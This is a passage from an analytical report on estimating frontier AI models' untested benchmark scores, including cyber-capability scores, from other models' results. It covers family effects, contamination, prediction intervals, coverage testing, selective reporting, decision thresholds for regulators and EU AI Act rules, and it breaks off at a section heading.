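A developer can train a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains without showing it the actual questions. For example, the developer might train it on thousands of four-option academic questions before testing it on MMLU. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) regard this practice as legitimate but argue that it can make one family seem better than another when the only difference is how much preparation each has had.

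Their remedy was to fine-tune every base model on the same task-related data before testing it on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models had outscored older ones with similar compute, but the difference disappeared after this fine-tuning.

Frontier developers now prepare their models more elaborately. Epoch AI notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including reinforcement-learning environments that imitate work in particular industries. If B has built such environments for finding software flaws and A has not, predictions from general benchmarks will underestimate B's score on a cyberattack test. The extra preparation would make B's model better at the dangerous task itself, not just at the test.

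#### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data. If contamination has inflated B's known scores, the estimate for the missing test will be too high. The estimate will also be too high if other developers' models were trained on the missing test, because it then reflects what a contaminated model would score.

Smola simulated contamination by raising some models' scores on one benchmark by up to a fifth of the score range. In the most severe version, which affected 30% of the models, his preferred method never chose that benchmark among its first five. The uneven inflation had weakened the benchmark's correlations with the others, making it less useful for predicting them. The official cannot rely on this safeguard if only B's model was trained on the questions, because the other models' scores would show nothing unusual and the method would treat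 B's inflated score as genuine.

#### The harness

A difference in harness can look like a difference between families. Suppose B's model scores 60% on a test with the standard harness and 90% with a harness that uses B's own features for managing the model's working context.

The model and the test are the same, but the scores differ by 30 points. If an official compared A's score from the standard harness with B's score from the one B designed, much of the apparent difference between the families could come from the harnesses.

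The 60% is the figure to compare with other developers' results from the standard harness. If users can obtain the same features, the 90% may be the better measure of danger, because it is closer to what they could achieve with the model. An official should predict each figure from data of the same kind.

The way answers are marked can also change. The second Open LLM Leaderboard used three successive versions of its marking software for the mathematics tasks. Smola left those tasks out of his main comparison of older and newer models on that leaderboard because the software version varied with the submission date. Zhang and colleagues found that the ceiling for mathematics kept rising on the same leaderboard, but some of that rise could come from changes in the marking rather than in the models.

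### What remains under equal conditions

Much of the family effect remains when all models are tested the same way. Cai and colleagues use scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests every model under the same conditions, and their formula also accounts for model size and amount of training text. The factor of about five remains after both adjustments, so neither the test harness nor the split of compute between size and text can explain most of it.

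Age explains another part of the departure, but Mertens and colleagues still found a 41-fold spread in efficiency after adjusting for release period. Cai and colleagues did not make this adjustment, so some of their family effect may reflect differences between older and newer recipes.

The fine-tuning experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed much more of the difference, but it was narrower, covering only base models, two benchmarks and a comparison of older with newer models. It does not show that fine-tuning would remove all differences between today's developers, particularly on multi-step tasks that lack a large set of practice questions.

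No experiment has yet equalised everything at once. For closed models, an outsider can at most fix the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget, because equal fine-tuning requires access that developers may not grant. Fine-tuning also changes what a score indicates, from how the model performs as released to what someone could get out of it with further training. For a model with public weights, the score after fine-tuning may be more relevant to safety, because anyone with enough skill and hardware can do that training.

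## Stating the uncertainty and testing it

Family effects persist even when every model is tested under the same conditions, so an estimate for developer B's model needs a range. This is usually a prediction interval, which is meant to contain a new model's actual score with a stated probability, such as 95%. The official also needs evidence that the method's past intervals contained about that share of actual scores.

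### Why the band around a curve is too narrow

Statistical software often draws a shaded band around a fitted curve. This is usually a confidence band, which shows how precisely the data determine the average curve, not how far individual models lie from it. With data on a thousand families, a researcher would know the average curve almost exactly but still could not tell whether the next family would lie above or below it.

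Suppose the pooled curve gives B's model a logit of 0.4, or a score of 60%. Three independent errors could make this wrong, each following a normal distribution:

- The curve's own parameters are uncertain, because a different sample of models would have given a slightly different curve. This error has a standard deviation of 0.2 logits.
- Families differ from the curve with a standard deviation of 0.8.
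- Individual models differ from their family's curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which includes the noise of the test.

The confidence band includes only the first error. It runs from 0.4 − 1.96 × 0.2 to 0.4 + 1.96 × 0.2, which corresponds to scores of 50% to 69%. The prediction interval must include all three errors. They are independent, so their variances add. The total standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.88, and the 95% interval runs from 21% to 89%.

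Suppose the regulator worries about models that score above 70%, a logit of 0.85. If the curve's parameters were the only source of error, the chance that B's model exceeds 70% would be about 1%. With all three errors, it is 31%. An official who mistook the confidence band for a prediction interval would treat a 31% risk as a risk of about 1%.

More data of the same kind would hardly help. Four times as many models might halve the first error to 0.1. That would shrink the confidence band to 55–64%, but the prediction interval would still be 22–89%.

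A score from another model in the same family helps much more. Suppose a smaller model from B's family takes the test and scores exactly as the curve predicted. The family's offset is then probably small, but it may not be zero, because the smaller model has its own scatter of 0.3. The remaining variance of the offset is (0.8² × 0.3²) / (0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.079, a standard deviation of 0.28. Assuming for simplicity that the uncertainty about the curve stays the same, the total standard deviation falls to 0.46.

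| Errors included | Standard deviation (logits) | 95% range | Chance of exceeding 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve's parameters only | 0.20 | 50–69% | 1% |
| All three, unseen family | 0.88 | 21–89% | 31% |
| All three, one sibling scored as predicted | 0.46 | 38–79% | 16% |
| All three, family offset known to be zero | 0.36 | 42–75% | 11% |

The chance of exceeding 70% fell because the sibling scored as predicted. If the sibling had scored 0.6 logits above the curve, the estimate for B's model would have risen to 72%, with an interval of 51–86% and a 57% chance of exceeding 70%. A second sibling that also scored as predicted would narrow the interval only from 38–79% to 40–77%.

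### Building the interval by simulation

Cai and colleagues, who treat family effects as random draws, cannot simply add up variances, because their formula has several correlated skills and a guessing rate. They simulate the target's score many times instead:

1. Draw a set of parameters, such as the test's difficulty and the effect of model size, from a normal distribution around the estimates.
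2. Draw a family effect that is consistent with the scores of the family's other models. For a family with no scores, this would be a draw from the distribution across all families.
3. Calculate the expected score from these values and the target's size and training tokens, then draw an actual score around it.
4. After many repetitions, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated scores as the limits of the 95% interval.

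The first three steps correspond to the three errors in the example. An official could also estimate the chance of exceeding the 70% threshold by counting the simulated scores above it.

In the third step, the score comes from a beta distribution, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Its variance is μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ), where μ is the expected score and φ is a constant for each benchmark. With μ at 0.6 and φ at 45, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, which matches the example's 0.3 logits.

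The procedure simplifies in two ways. It draws the family effect using the best estimates of the parameters instead of the parameters drawn in the first step, so it ignores any connection between the two errors. It also assumes that a model's scores on different tests are independent once its family, size and training text are known. If B's model is unusually strong for its family on every cyberattack test, the calculated chance that it exceeds the threshold on two of them could be too low.

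#### What the published intervals show

Cai and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for ten models (their figure caption says eleven), including Llama-3-70B, Qwen-2-72B and Gemma-2-9B. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores, but they don't give the exact share. Ten models on 12 benchmarks would give 120 intervals, and about six of those should miss the actual score. "Nearly all" is consistent with that, but also with intervals that are wider than necessary. The ten models also come from only six product lines, because several are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

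Most of the intervals were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA, which tests advanced science, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Wide intervals are appropriate for tests like these because scores do not rise steadily with model size.

These results resemble the third row of the table above, not the second, because the data included smaller models from the same family as each test model. The researchers removed only related models of the same size, such as Llama-3-70B when they predicted scores for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

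Siblings also affect why the intervals are wide. When the researchers fixed the parameters and the family effect at their average values, most of the width remained, so the width came mainly from the scatter of individual scores. This may not hold for an unseen family. In the worked example, the family effect accounts for 83% of the variance without a sibling and 38% with one.

The researchers also ran simulations in which their model was correct by design, but these tested the intervals for its parameters, not for new models' scores. The 95% intervals for the effects of size and training text contained the true values 91% to 100% of the time. Coverage was much lower for some other parameters. For one benchmark's difficulty, it fell from 90% with 100 simulated families to 53% with 200. A small, persistent bias would produce this pattern, because more data narrows the interval without removing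 the bias.

### How random splits flatter a method

The simplest way to test a prediction method is to hide some of the known scores at random and predict them from the rest. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading this can be. The study used 56,143 results for 51 models from six families on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Each record gives the model's family and size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score.

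With records hidden at random, the researchers' two best methods, a neural network and a set of decision trees, both reached an R² of 0.95, with a typical error of 5 points. But this test is easy because the data may still contain records very similar to the hidden one. For example, if the hidden record is a model's score with two worked examples, the data may include its scores on the same task with one and three. The researchers then removed larger blocks of records.

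| Records removed together | R², neural network | R², decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One model on one task | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| One family on one task | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 0.77 |

In the hardest version, the typical error was 8 points for the neural network and 11 for the trees. The random split had made both methods look too accurate and hidden the difference between them. Predicting a completely unseen family is harder still, because the held-out families in this test had scores on the other two-thirds of the tasks.

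Ye and colleagues also tried to predict the largest model of a family from all the other data, including results from the family's smaller models. R² was 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-3 but only 0.15 for Google's PaLM, so an average would describe neither family. The typical error for PaLM was 27 points. Its predictions may have been less accurate partly because it had only two smaller versions.

The PaLM result also shows how information about the target can leak into a test. When the researchers used a tenth of the largest model's records only to choose the method's settings, not to fit it, R² rose from 0.15 to 0.57. A fair test therefore requires choosing the settings on other models. In a separate experiment on selecting informative tasks, the researchers guarded against this leak by selecting tasks with one model family and evaluating the selection on another.

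Six families are very few, and three of them are versions of Google's BIG-G with similar training. The models are also old.

#### Later results on frontier models

More recently, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks. Their table is 23% filled and larger than the BenchPress data that Smola used. Their method, also called BenchPress, describes each model by two factors on the logit scale and uses them to predict missing scores. When they hid some known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points.

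The researchers also predicted 27 newer models, using only five of each model's own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, so predicting forward in time reduced accuracy only slightly. This is encouraging for an official who has several of B's scores. But a developer's earlier models could remain in the data, so this did not test predictions for unseen families.

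A median error is also a poor guide to the worst cases, since half of the errors are larger. If the errors were normally distributed, a median of 4.83 points would imply a 95% interval of about 14 points on either side of the estimate. Large errors are commonly more frequent in this kind of data than in a normal distribution, and the interval would then have to be wider.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each prediction a 90% interval based on conformal prediction, which uses a method's past errors to set the interval's width. In the simplest version, a researcher predicts n known scores, ranks the errors from smallest to largest, and selects the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest. The interval extends by that amount on either side of the new prediction.

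The method requires the new case to resemble past ones, but the errors don't have to be normally distributed. The researchers also consider how many scores are available for the model and the benchmark, whether the data include similar models and tests, how recent those models are, and how much several prediction methods disagree.

### Designing a test for an untested rival

A validation test should give the method the same information the official has. If no model in B's family has a score, the researcher should remove each test family completely, along with fine-tuned versions and other derivatives. If the official has scores for only one small sibling, the researcher should keep exactly one small sibling from each test family in the data.

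The fit should also use only models released before the target, since a random split lets the method learn from models released later. Zhang and colleagues followed this rule for their compute ceiling, but only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. Ruan and colleagues predicted stronger models from weaker ones but did not hold out whole families.

An official may face all three difficulties at once, with a target model that is new, stronger than earlier models and from an unseen family. A method that passes a separate test of each difficulty may still fail when they occur together. Bowyer and colleagues' method lost almost no accuracy on unfamiliar families but a great deal on stronger models.

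#### Checking coverage

For each held-out model, the researcher records whether the actual score fell inside the 95% interval. About 95% of the scores should, but a small test is weak evidence that the method achieves this. If the true coverage were only 80%, so that scores fell outside the intervals four times as often as claimed, ten independent intervals would still all contain the actual scores about 11% of the time.

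Coverage can also look right on average when intervals are too wide for small models and too narrow for large ones, because the two errors can cancel. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping models by compute and calculating coverage in each group. They also keep the sign of the error, which shows whether too many or too few models exceed the ceiling. In mathematics, too many models exceeded it, mainly in the earliest comparison.

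The researcher should also report the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0% to 100% never misses. The interval score, a standard measure, is the width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 for each percentage point by which the actual score falls outside the interval. If B's model scored 85%, the interval of 21–89% would have an interval score of 68, its width, while the interval of 38–79% would have a much worse one, 41 + 6 × 40 = 281. If B's model scored 60%, both intervals would contain the result, and the narrower one would have the better interval score, 41 rather than 68.

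Any average should be reported with the results for each family. A method that covers 98% of scores in nine families and 50% in the tenth covers about 93% overall, if the families are equally large. That average looks acceptable, but the method may cover far fewer of B's scores if B's family resembles the tenth. The official should try to find out whether the families with the worst coverage share a feature with B's, such as heavy use of reinforcement learning.

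#### Recording the prediction in advance

Researchers who test several methods on the same old data may choose one that did well there by chance. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues preregistered their fitted formulas, recording them before the results to be predicted existed, and committed to updating the accuracy figures as new models appeared. A regulator could similarly publish its interval for each new model before anyone runs the test. After a few years, it would have a record of how often its intervals contained the actual scores for the models it cares about.

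### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

On a very hard test, models that score zero may differ greatly in ability. Suppose B's small sibling solves none of 100 problems. Its true success rate could plausibly be anything up to 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. If the target, B's larger model, is 2 logits stronger, a true rate of 3% for the sibling implies a score of 19% for the target, while a rate of 0.1% implies less than 1%.

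A formula can make a prediction of a very low score look far more certain than it is. In the beta distribution, the standard deviation shrinks as the expected score approaches zero. With φ at 45 and an expected score of 2%, it is only 2 percentage points. This measures how much the score would vary if the expected score were correct, but near zero the main uncertainty is the expected score itself.

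Results from other families can help if some of their models have already risen above the floor. Ye and colleagues found that one arithmetic task, known for sudden jumps in performance, was among the easiest to predict. They think their method had learned the pattern from other models or from the same model with a different number of worked examples. But the method also predicted jumps that did not happen, and overestimation was a common error among the cases they inspected. They picked some of those cases for their poor results, so the sample is not representative.

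Intervals become narrow at the top of the scale for a similar reason. With the same total error of 0.88 logits as in the worked example, a predicted score of 97% has an interval of 85–99%, which is 14 points wide. The interval for a prediction of 60% is 68 points wide, although the uncertainty about the model's ability is the same. Including many saturated tests in a validation study will therefore lower the average error without making the method better at predicting harder tests.

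The curve may also level off below 100%, for example because some official answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by estimating the curve's upper limit from the data. This works only if some models have come close to the limit. If all the models are still on the steep part, a curve that levels off at 80% may fit as well as one that continues to 100%, but the two will give different predictions for a much stronger model.

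### Few families, and related ones

The worked example assumed that the spread between families was known to be 0.8 logits. At the frontier, a researcher might have to estimate it from six developers. Even if their offsets are independent and normally distributed, an estimate of 0.8 from six families is compatible with a true spread from 0.5 to 2.0. The prediction interval for B's model would be 31–83% with a spread of 0.5 and 3–99% with a spread of 2.0.

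Conformal prediction is also limited by the number of families. If the families are the independent cases, a 90% interval requires errors from at least nine of them, and a 95% interval requires at least 19. With fewer, the method cannot give a finite limit, because the required rank exceeds the number of errors available. Counting many benchmarks per family provides more errors, but errors from the same family tend to go in the same direction, so they are not independent evidence about the next developer.

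Some families are also related. If several developers distilled their models from the same larger model, those models share its strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the true spread between unrelated families is 0.8 logits, but the offsets of the families in the data have a correlation of 0.5. The researcher will then see a spread of about 0.57. The resulting interval for B's model would be 29–85%, and it would contain an unrelated newcomer's score about 87% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The shared offset also shifts the average curve, which would lower the coverage further.

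Distillation can spoil a held-out-family test too. If the researcher removes one family but leaves its teacher model or another student of the same teacher, the remaining data still contain much of what made the family distinctive. Removing all related families together is safest, but this is difficult for closed models because developers may not disclose which models produced their training text.

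Knowing the relationship, however, can improve an estimate. An official who learned that B had distilled its model from A's could give A's result more weight than other developers' results. But the official would still need to know how closely other distilled models have followed their teachers on that kind of test.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

Prediction from other benchmarks assumes that the known scores are a fair sample of the model's results. Cai and colleagues assume that, after accounting for a model's abilities, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. This is fairly reasonable for their data, where many scores are missing because a model appeared on only one version of the leaderboard. They acknowledge that their results could still be biased if whether a score is missing depends on unseen results for particular benchmarks. This happens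 when a developer leaves out disappointing results.

The effect can be large. Suppose B runs ten benchmarks, its scores scatter around the model's true level with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and it publishes the five results that most exceeded expectations. Those five will be 0.22 logits too high on average. If the official doesn't correct for this, an estimate that should be 60% becomes 65%.

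Hiding published scores and predicting them cannot reveal this bias, because the hidden scores went through the same selection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers' own figures may be too high, and that their method predicts scores as they would appear in the public record, not as a controlled test would measure them. When sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's release announcement to independent leaderboards. They also cite evidence that a score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs because of randomness in the model's answers, and by more than 5 points with a different harness.

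Their reliability results may also be too favourable for a newly announced model. To keep the table reasonably full, they included only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with results for at least eight models. Merging duplicates and applying these limits reduced the original 188 models to 84. A model announced with three selected scores would have been excluded.

About half of the scores in the table come from sources other than the model's developer. A researcher could check for selective reporting by predicting these independent scores from the developer's published ones and seeing whether the predictions tend to be too high. The official could also ask B which benchmarks it ran but did not publish, and pay particular attention to tests that B reported for its previous model but not for the new one.

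For ordinary benchmarks, an unpublished result is probably lower than the published ones would suggest. The official cannot assume this for a dangerous-capability test. A developer might leave out a low score because it looks unimpressive, or a high one because it would invite scrutiny. Without knowing the reason, the official should widen the interval in both directions.

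## Which regulatory decisions an estimate can support

In the worked example, an official who knew little beyond training compute estimated that B's model would score between 21% and 89% on a test, with a 31% chance of a score above 70%. That estimate is far too uncertain to show that the model is dangerous, but it could justify testing the model, because a needless test does much less harm than a needless ban. Before weighing those harms, the official needs some assurance that methods developed on ordinary benchmarks also work for dangerous-capability tests.

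### Predicting dangerous capabilities from ordinary scores

There is some reason to expect that general capability scores can help predict a missing safety score. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The paper presented this as a warning that developers could pass off ordinary progress as progress in safety, but the same correlation is useful for prediction. However, the models it studied are now more than two years old, and the term "safety benchmark" covers very different kinds of test.

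A safeguard test measures what a model refuses to do, unlike a dangerous-capability test, which measures what it can do. Refusals depend on each developer's choices, so another developer's results are a poor guide to them. For example, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, an open model from China, answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The test recorded only whether a model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct, so it provides no evidence about skill in biology.

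CAISI's results allow a small check on how well scores on ordinary tasks predict scores on cyberattack tasks. PortBench, an unpublished software test, measures how well a model rewrites programs in another language. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult security puzzles. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.

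| Model | Developer | PortBench | GPQA Diamond (science) | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 42% | 91% | 39% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44% | 90% | 32% (partly estimated) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61% | 91% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 78% | 96% | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 80% | 93% | 66% | 57% |

PortBench ranks the four models tested on ExploitBench in the same order as ExploitBench does, though a random ranking would match one time in 24. GPQA Diamond is almost useless for predicting this ranking because all five models score close to its maximum. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 score the same on GPQA Diamond, but Opus 4.8 scores 17 points higher on ExploitBench.

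Two models that score about the same on one cyber test can score very differently on another. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are within 3 points of each other on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive. The 22-point gap is more than five times its standard error. An official who had only the ExploitBench results would have expected the two models to do about equally well on CTF-Archive.

CAISI calculates a separate capability estimate for cyber skills. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but in cyber tests it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Judging its cyber skills by the general estimate would have understated them by about two months of progress. That is a modest error, but Z.ai had published no cyber results, so an outsider could not have corrected it before CAISI's test.

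#### A lag between developers as a predictor

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how far the best open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

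An official could turn this into a crude forecast that the next leading open model will match closed models four to seven months older. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the forecast implies it would resemble closed models from between mid-December 2025 and mid-March 2026. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. That result is compatible with the forecast, but one model is a weak test.

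The average also doesn't show that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The regulator therefore has to decide, before anyone estimates a score, whether the threshold concerns average performance, the best of several attempts or one particular stage of an attack.

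UK AISI warns that its measured lag does not indicate whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and that the lag supports no inference about other capabilities. Results in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* fit the second warning. Models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, but no model completed cyber tasks that call for more than ten years of experience until 2025. The two baselines are not equally hard, so the dates do not give a lag between the fields, but they do show that an official cannot use one field's timetable for the other.

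The April jumps also show that predicting one developer's results from another's can succeed or fail. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family. An official who had seen Mythos Preview's results and expected the same of OpenAI's next flagship would have been right, but would have been wrong to expect the same of Kimi K3 three months later. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weaker results. If so, ordinary benchmarks may overstate the cyber skills of distilled models, but the two institutes did not test this.

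#### The shortage of comparable scores

CAISI based its overall capability estimates on 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Its cyber estimates use only four benchmarks, including two older ones it keeps for comparison with past models. The table above covers five models from four developers, and Kimi K3 adds a fifth developer. A 90% conformal interval for an unseen family needs errors from at least nine independent families, so these results are not enough to calculate one.

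The scores are not perfectly comparable either. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. A prediction based on those scores describes B's model without such filters, a version most of the public will never use.

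For cyber skills, the official can expect ordinary scores to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models of similar strength. For biology, none of these results shows that ordinary scores can separate strong current models from weak ones.

### When a probability justifies action

If the official acts and B's model turns out to be below the threshold, the action was a false alarm. If the official does nothing and the model is above it, that is a miss. Measure each cost as the extra loss compared with the right decision. Acting is then the cheaper choice on average when

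probability × cost of a miss > (1 − probability) × cost of a false alarm

which is the same as

probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose the official in the worked example, where the estimate was 31%, is considering a compulsory test. A needless test costs €2 million, mostly in staff time and delay. Failing to test a model that is above the threshold costs €40 million, because the regulator discovers the danger later and has less time to respond. The official should order the test if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 2 / (2 + 40), or 4.8%. At 31%, the expected cost is €1.4 million with the test and €12.4 million without it.

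Now suppose the official could halt B's training for a month during the test. A needless halt costs €300 million. A miss costs only the harm that might happen during that month, since the test result will then be available. If a model above the threshold has a 1% chance of causing €20 billion of damage in that time, for instance after someone steals it, the expected harm is €200 million. A halt is therefore justified only if the probability that B is above the threshold exceeds 300 / (300 + 200), or 60%. At 31%, a halt has an expected cost of €207 million, compared with €62 million for letting training continue.

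All these costs are invented, but the case for the test depends on them much less than the case against the halt. The test would still be justified unless a miss cost less than about €4.5 million, a ninth of the assumed figure. But if the chance of damage were 5% instead of 1%, the harm would be €1 billion, the probability needed would fall to 23%, and the rule would favour a halt. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe to within a factor of five, so people who disagree about it cannot use the rule to settle their argument, but they can use it to see that they disagree about the harm and not about the benchmark estimate.

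The official also has to use the right probability, because the 1% from the confidence band would not have justified even the test. Uncertainty about how much families differ matters less here. Across the plausible range given earlier for that spread, 0.5 to 2.0 logits, the chance of exceeding the threshold is between 23% and 41%. Throughout that range, the assumed costs favour a test but not a halt.

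### Five uses of an estimate

A regulator can use the same rule to rank its possible decisions. The costs in this table, in millions of euros, are again assumptions. "Interim conditions" are temporary limits on release, such as restricting access to vetted customers, until testing is complete.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Probability needed | Least information that could support it |
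|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the model on a watch list | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | Developer, date and rough compute |
| Request information | 0.2 | 10 | 2% | The same, with a stated reason |
| Order a test | 2 | 40 | 5% | Compute or other scores, with an interval tested on unseen families |
| Impose interim conditions | 80 | 120 | 40% | A sibling's score on the same kind of dangerous-capability test |
| Halt training or release | 300 | 200 | 60% | Results from the model itself |

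An estimate that is off by 20 points is still accurate enough for a watch list if it picks out the models that deserve attention first. Almost every frontier model would pass a 1% threshold, so staffing limits how many the official can follow, and the estimates can help decide which to follow first.

The natural next step is to ask B for information, because a few facts can greatly improve the estimate. B could supply the model's training compute, its relationship to earlier models, and its scores on the benchmarks that best predict the missing score. If B refuses, the official should keep the wide interval and not treat the refusal as evidence of a low score.

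For a compulsory test, the width of the interval matters less than whether its stated probability is accurate. With the uncertainty of the worked example, the rule would excuse only models with a central estimate below about 35%. If another model in the same family has taken the test and the uncertainty shrinks, the cutoff rises to about 52%. The better information avoids needless tests of models between the two cutoffs, but the official should test the strongest models in either case.

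The decision on interim conditions is closer. Under the assumed costs, a 31% chance is too low to justify them, but in the earlier example a sibling that scored 0.6 logits above the curve raised the chance to 57%, which would be enough. An error in the probability can therefore change the decision, so the official needs evidence that the method's probabilities have been accurate for similar models on similar tests. That evidence doesn't exist yet for biology, and for cyber skills it would come from a few developers.

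Although 57% is close to the 60% for a halt, a regulator should not halt a model on an estimate alone. A court or the public might expect closer to 95% certainty before accepting a halt. To give a 95% chance of a score above 70%, the central estimate would have to reach 91% for an unseen family, or 83% with one sibling. A direct test answers the question at much lower cost. When CAISI tests a model fully, its 95% interval can be as narrow as 27 points either side on its capability scale, or about 0.16 logits. The worked example's interval for an unseen family was about 11 times as wide.

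### What existing rules infer about a model

Regulators already draw conclusions about models from indirect evidence. The European Union has the most detailed rules on this.

#### The compute presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A plausible figure for the largest models of 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the threshold, so the presumption no longer separates the leading models from one another.

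The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so B's legal position can depend on what its rivals' models can do. Article 51 also allows classification below the compute threshold, based on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". That wording does not mention statistical estimates, but it seems broad enough to allow one as part of the evidence.

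The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. These arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and if the Commission rejects them, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation only after six months, and only with new reasons.

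The presumption resembles prediction from compute alone, but it triggers duties to assess and reduce risk rather than a ban. A developer with an inefficient model has to do some unnecessary assessment. This is a less serious error than a needless halt, so compute alone can be enough to justify risking it. The Commission's guidelines also address one weakness of compute as a measure. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), anyone deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose must include the compute used for the original model as well as for the distillation.

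#### Comparison with a safe model

Developers can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that has signed the Code may treat a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" if it compares well with a "safe reference model". The new model then needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the developer need not give outside evaluators free access to it after release.

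The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

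The Code assumes that a developer has visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another developer's model only if the developer has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including the parameters. B could therefore hardly use A's closed model as its reference. Even an open model might not qualify, since public weights do not reveal everything about how the model was trained.

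The new model must also meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The Code requires the developer to run those benchmarks, so a predicted score cannot replace a measured one. It also calls for a wide safety margin where information is lacking.

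*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the same provisions, gives the example of a developer training three sizes of Claude at once. If the developer can show that the largest model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the middle model, Sonnet, it can rely on the Opus assessment for Sonnet. This is an inference from a larger model to a smaller one in the same family, the case where inference is most reliable. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

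Another provision of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer to inference across families. Developers need not apply the Code's security measures, which protect models against theft, to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little. But the exemption does not specify how to compare the two models, and their ranking can depend on the benchmark. In the CAISI results, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 2 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on PortBench but 7 points behind on the security puzzles, where its score is partly an estimate. A developer that used one overall capability figure could therefore claim the exemption for a model that is weaker in general but more dangerous in one field.

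In other parts of the Code, estimates are one input among several. Developers should consider other companies' models and general trends when they analyse a risk, and they may use joint forecasts of when their own models will reach a higher level of danger. They must still evaluate the model itself before release.

#### Powers to investigate and intervene

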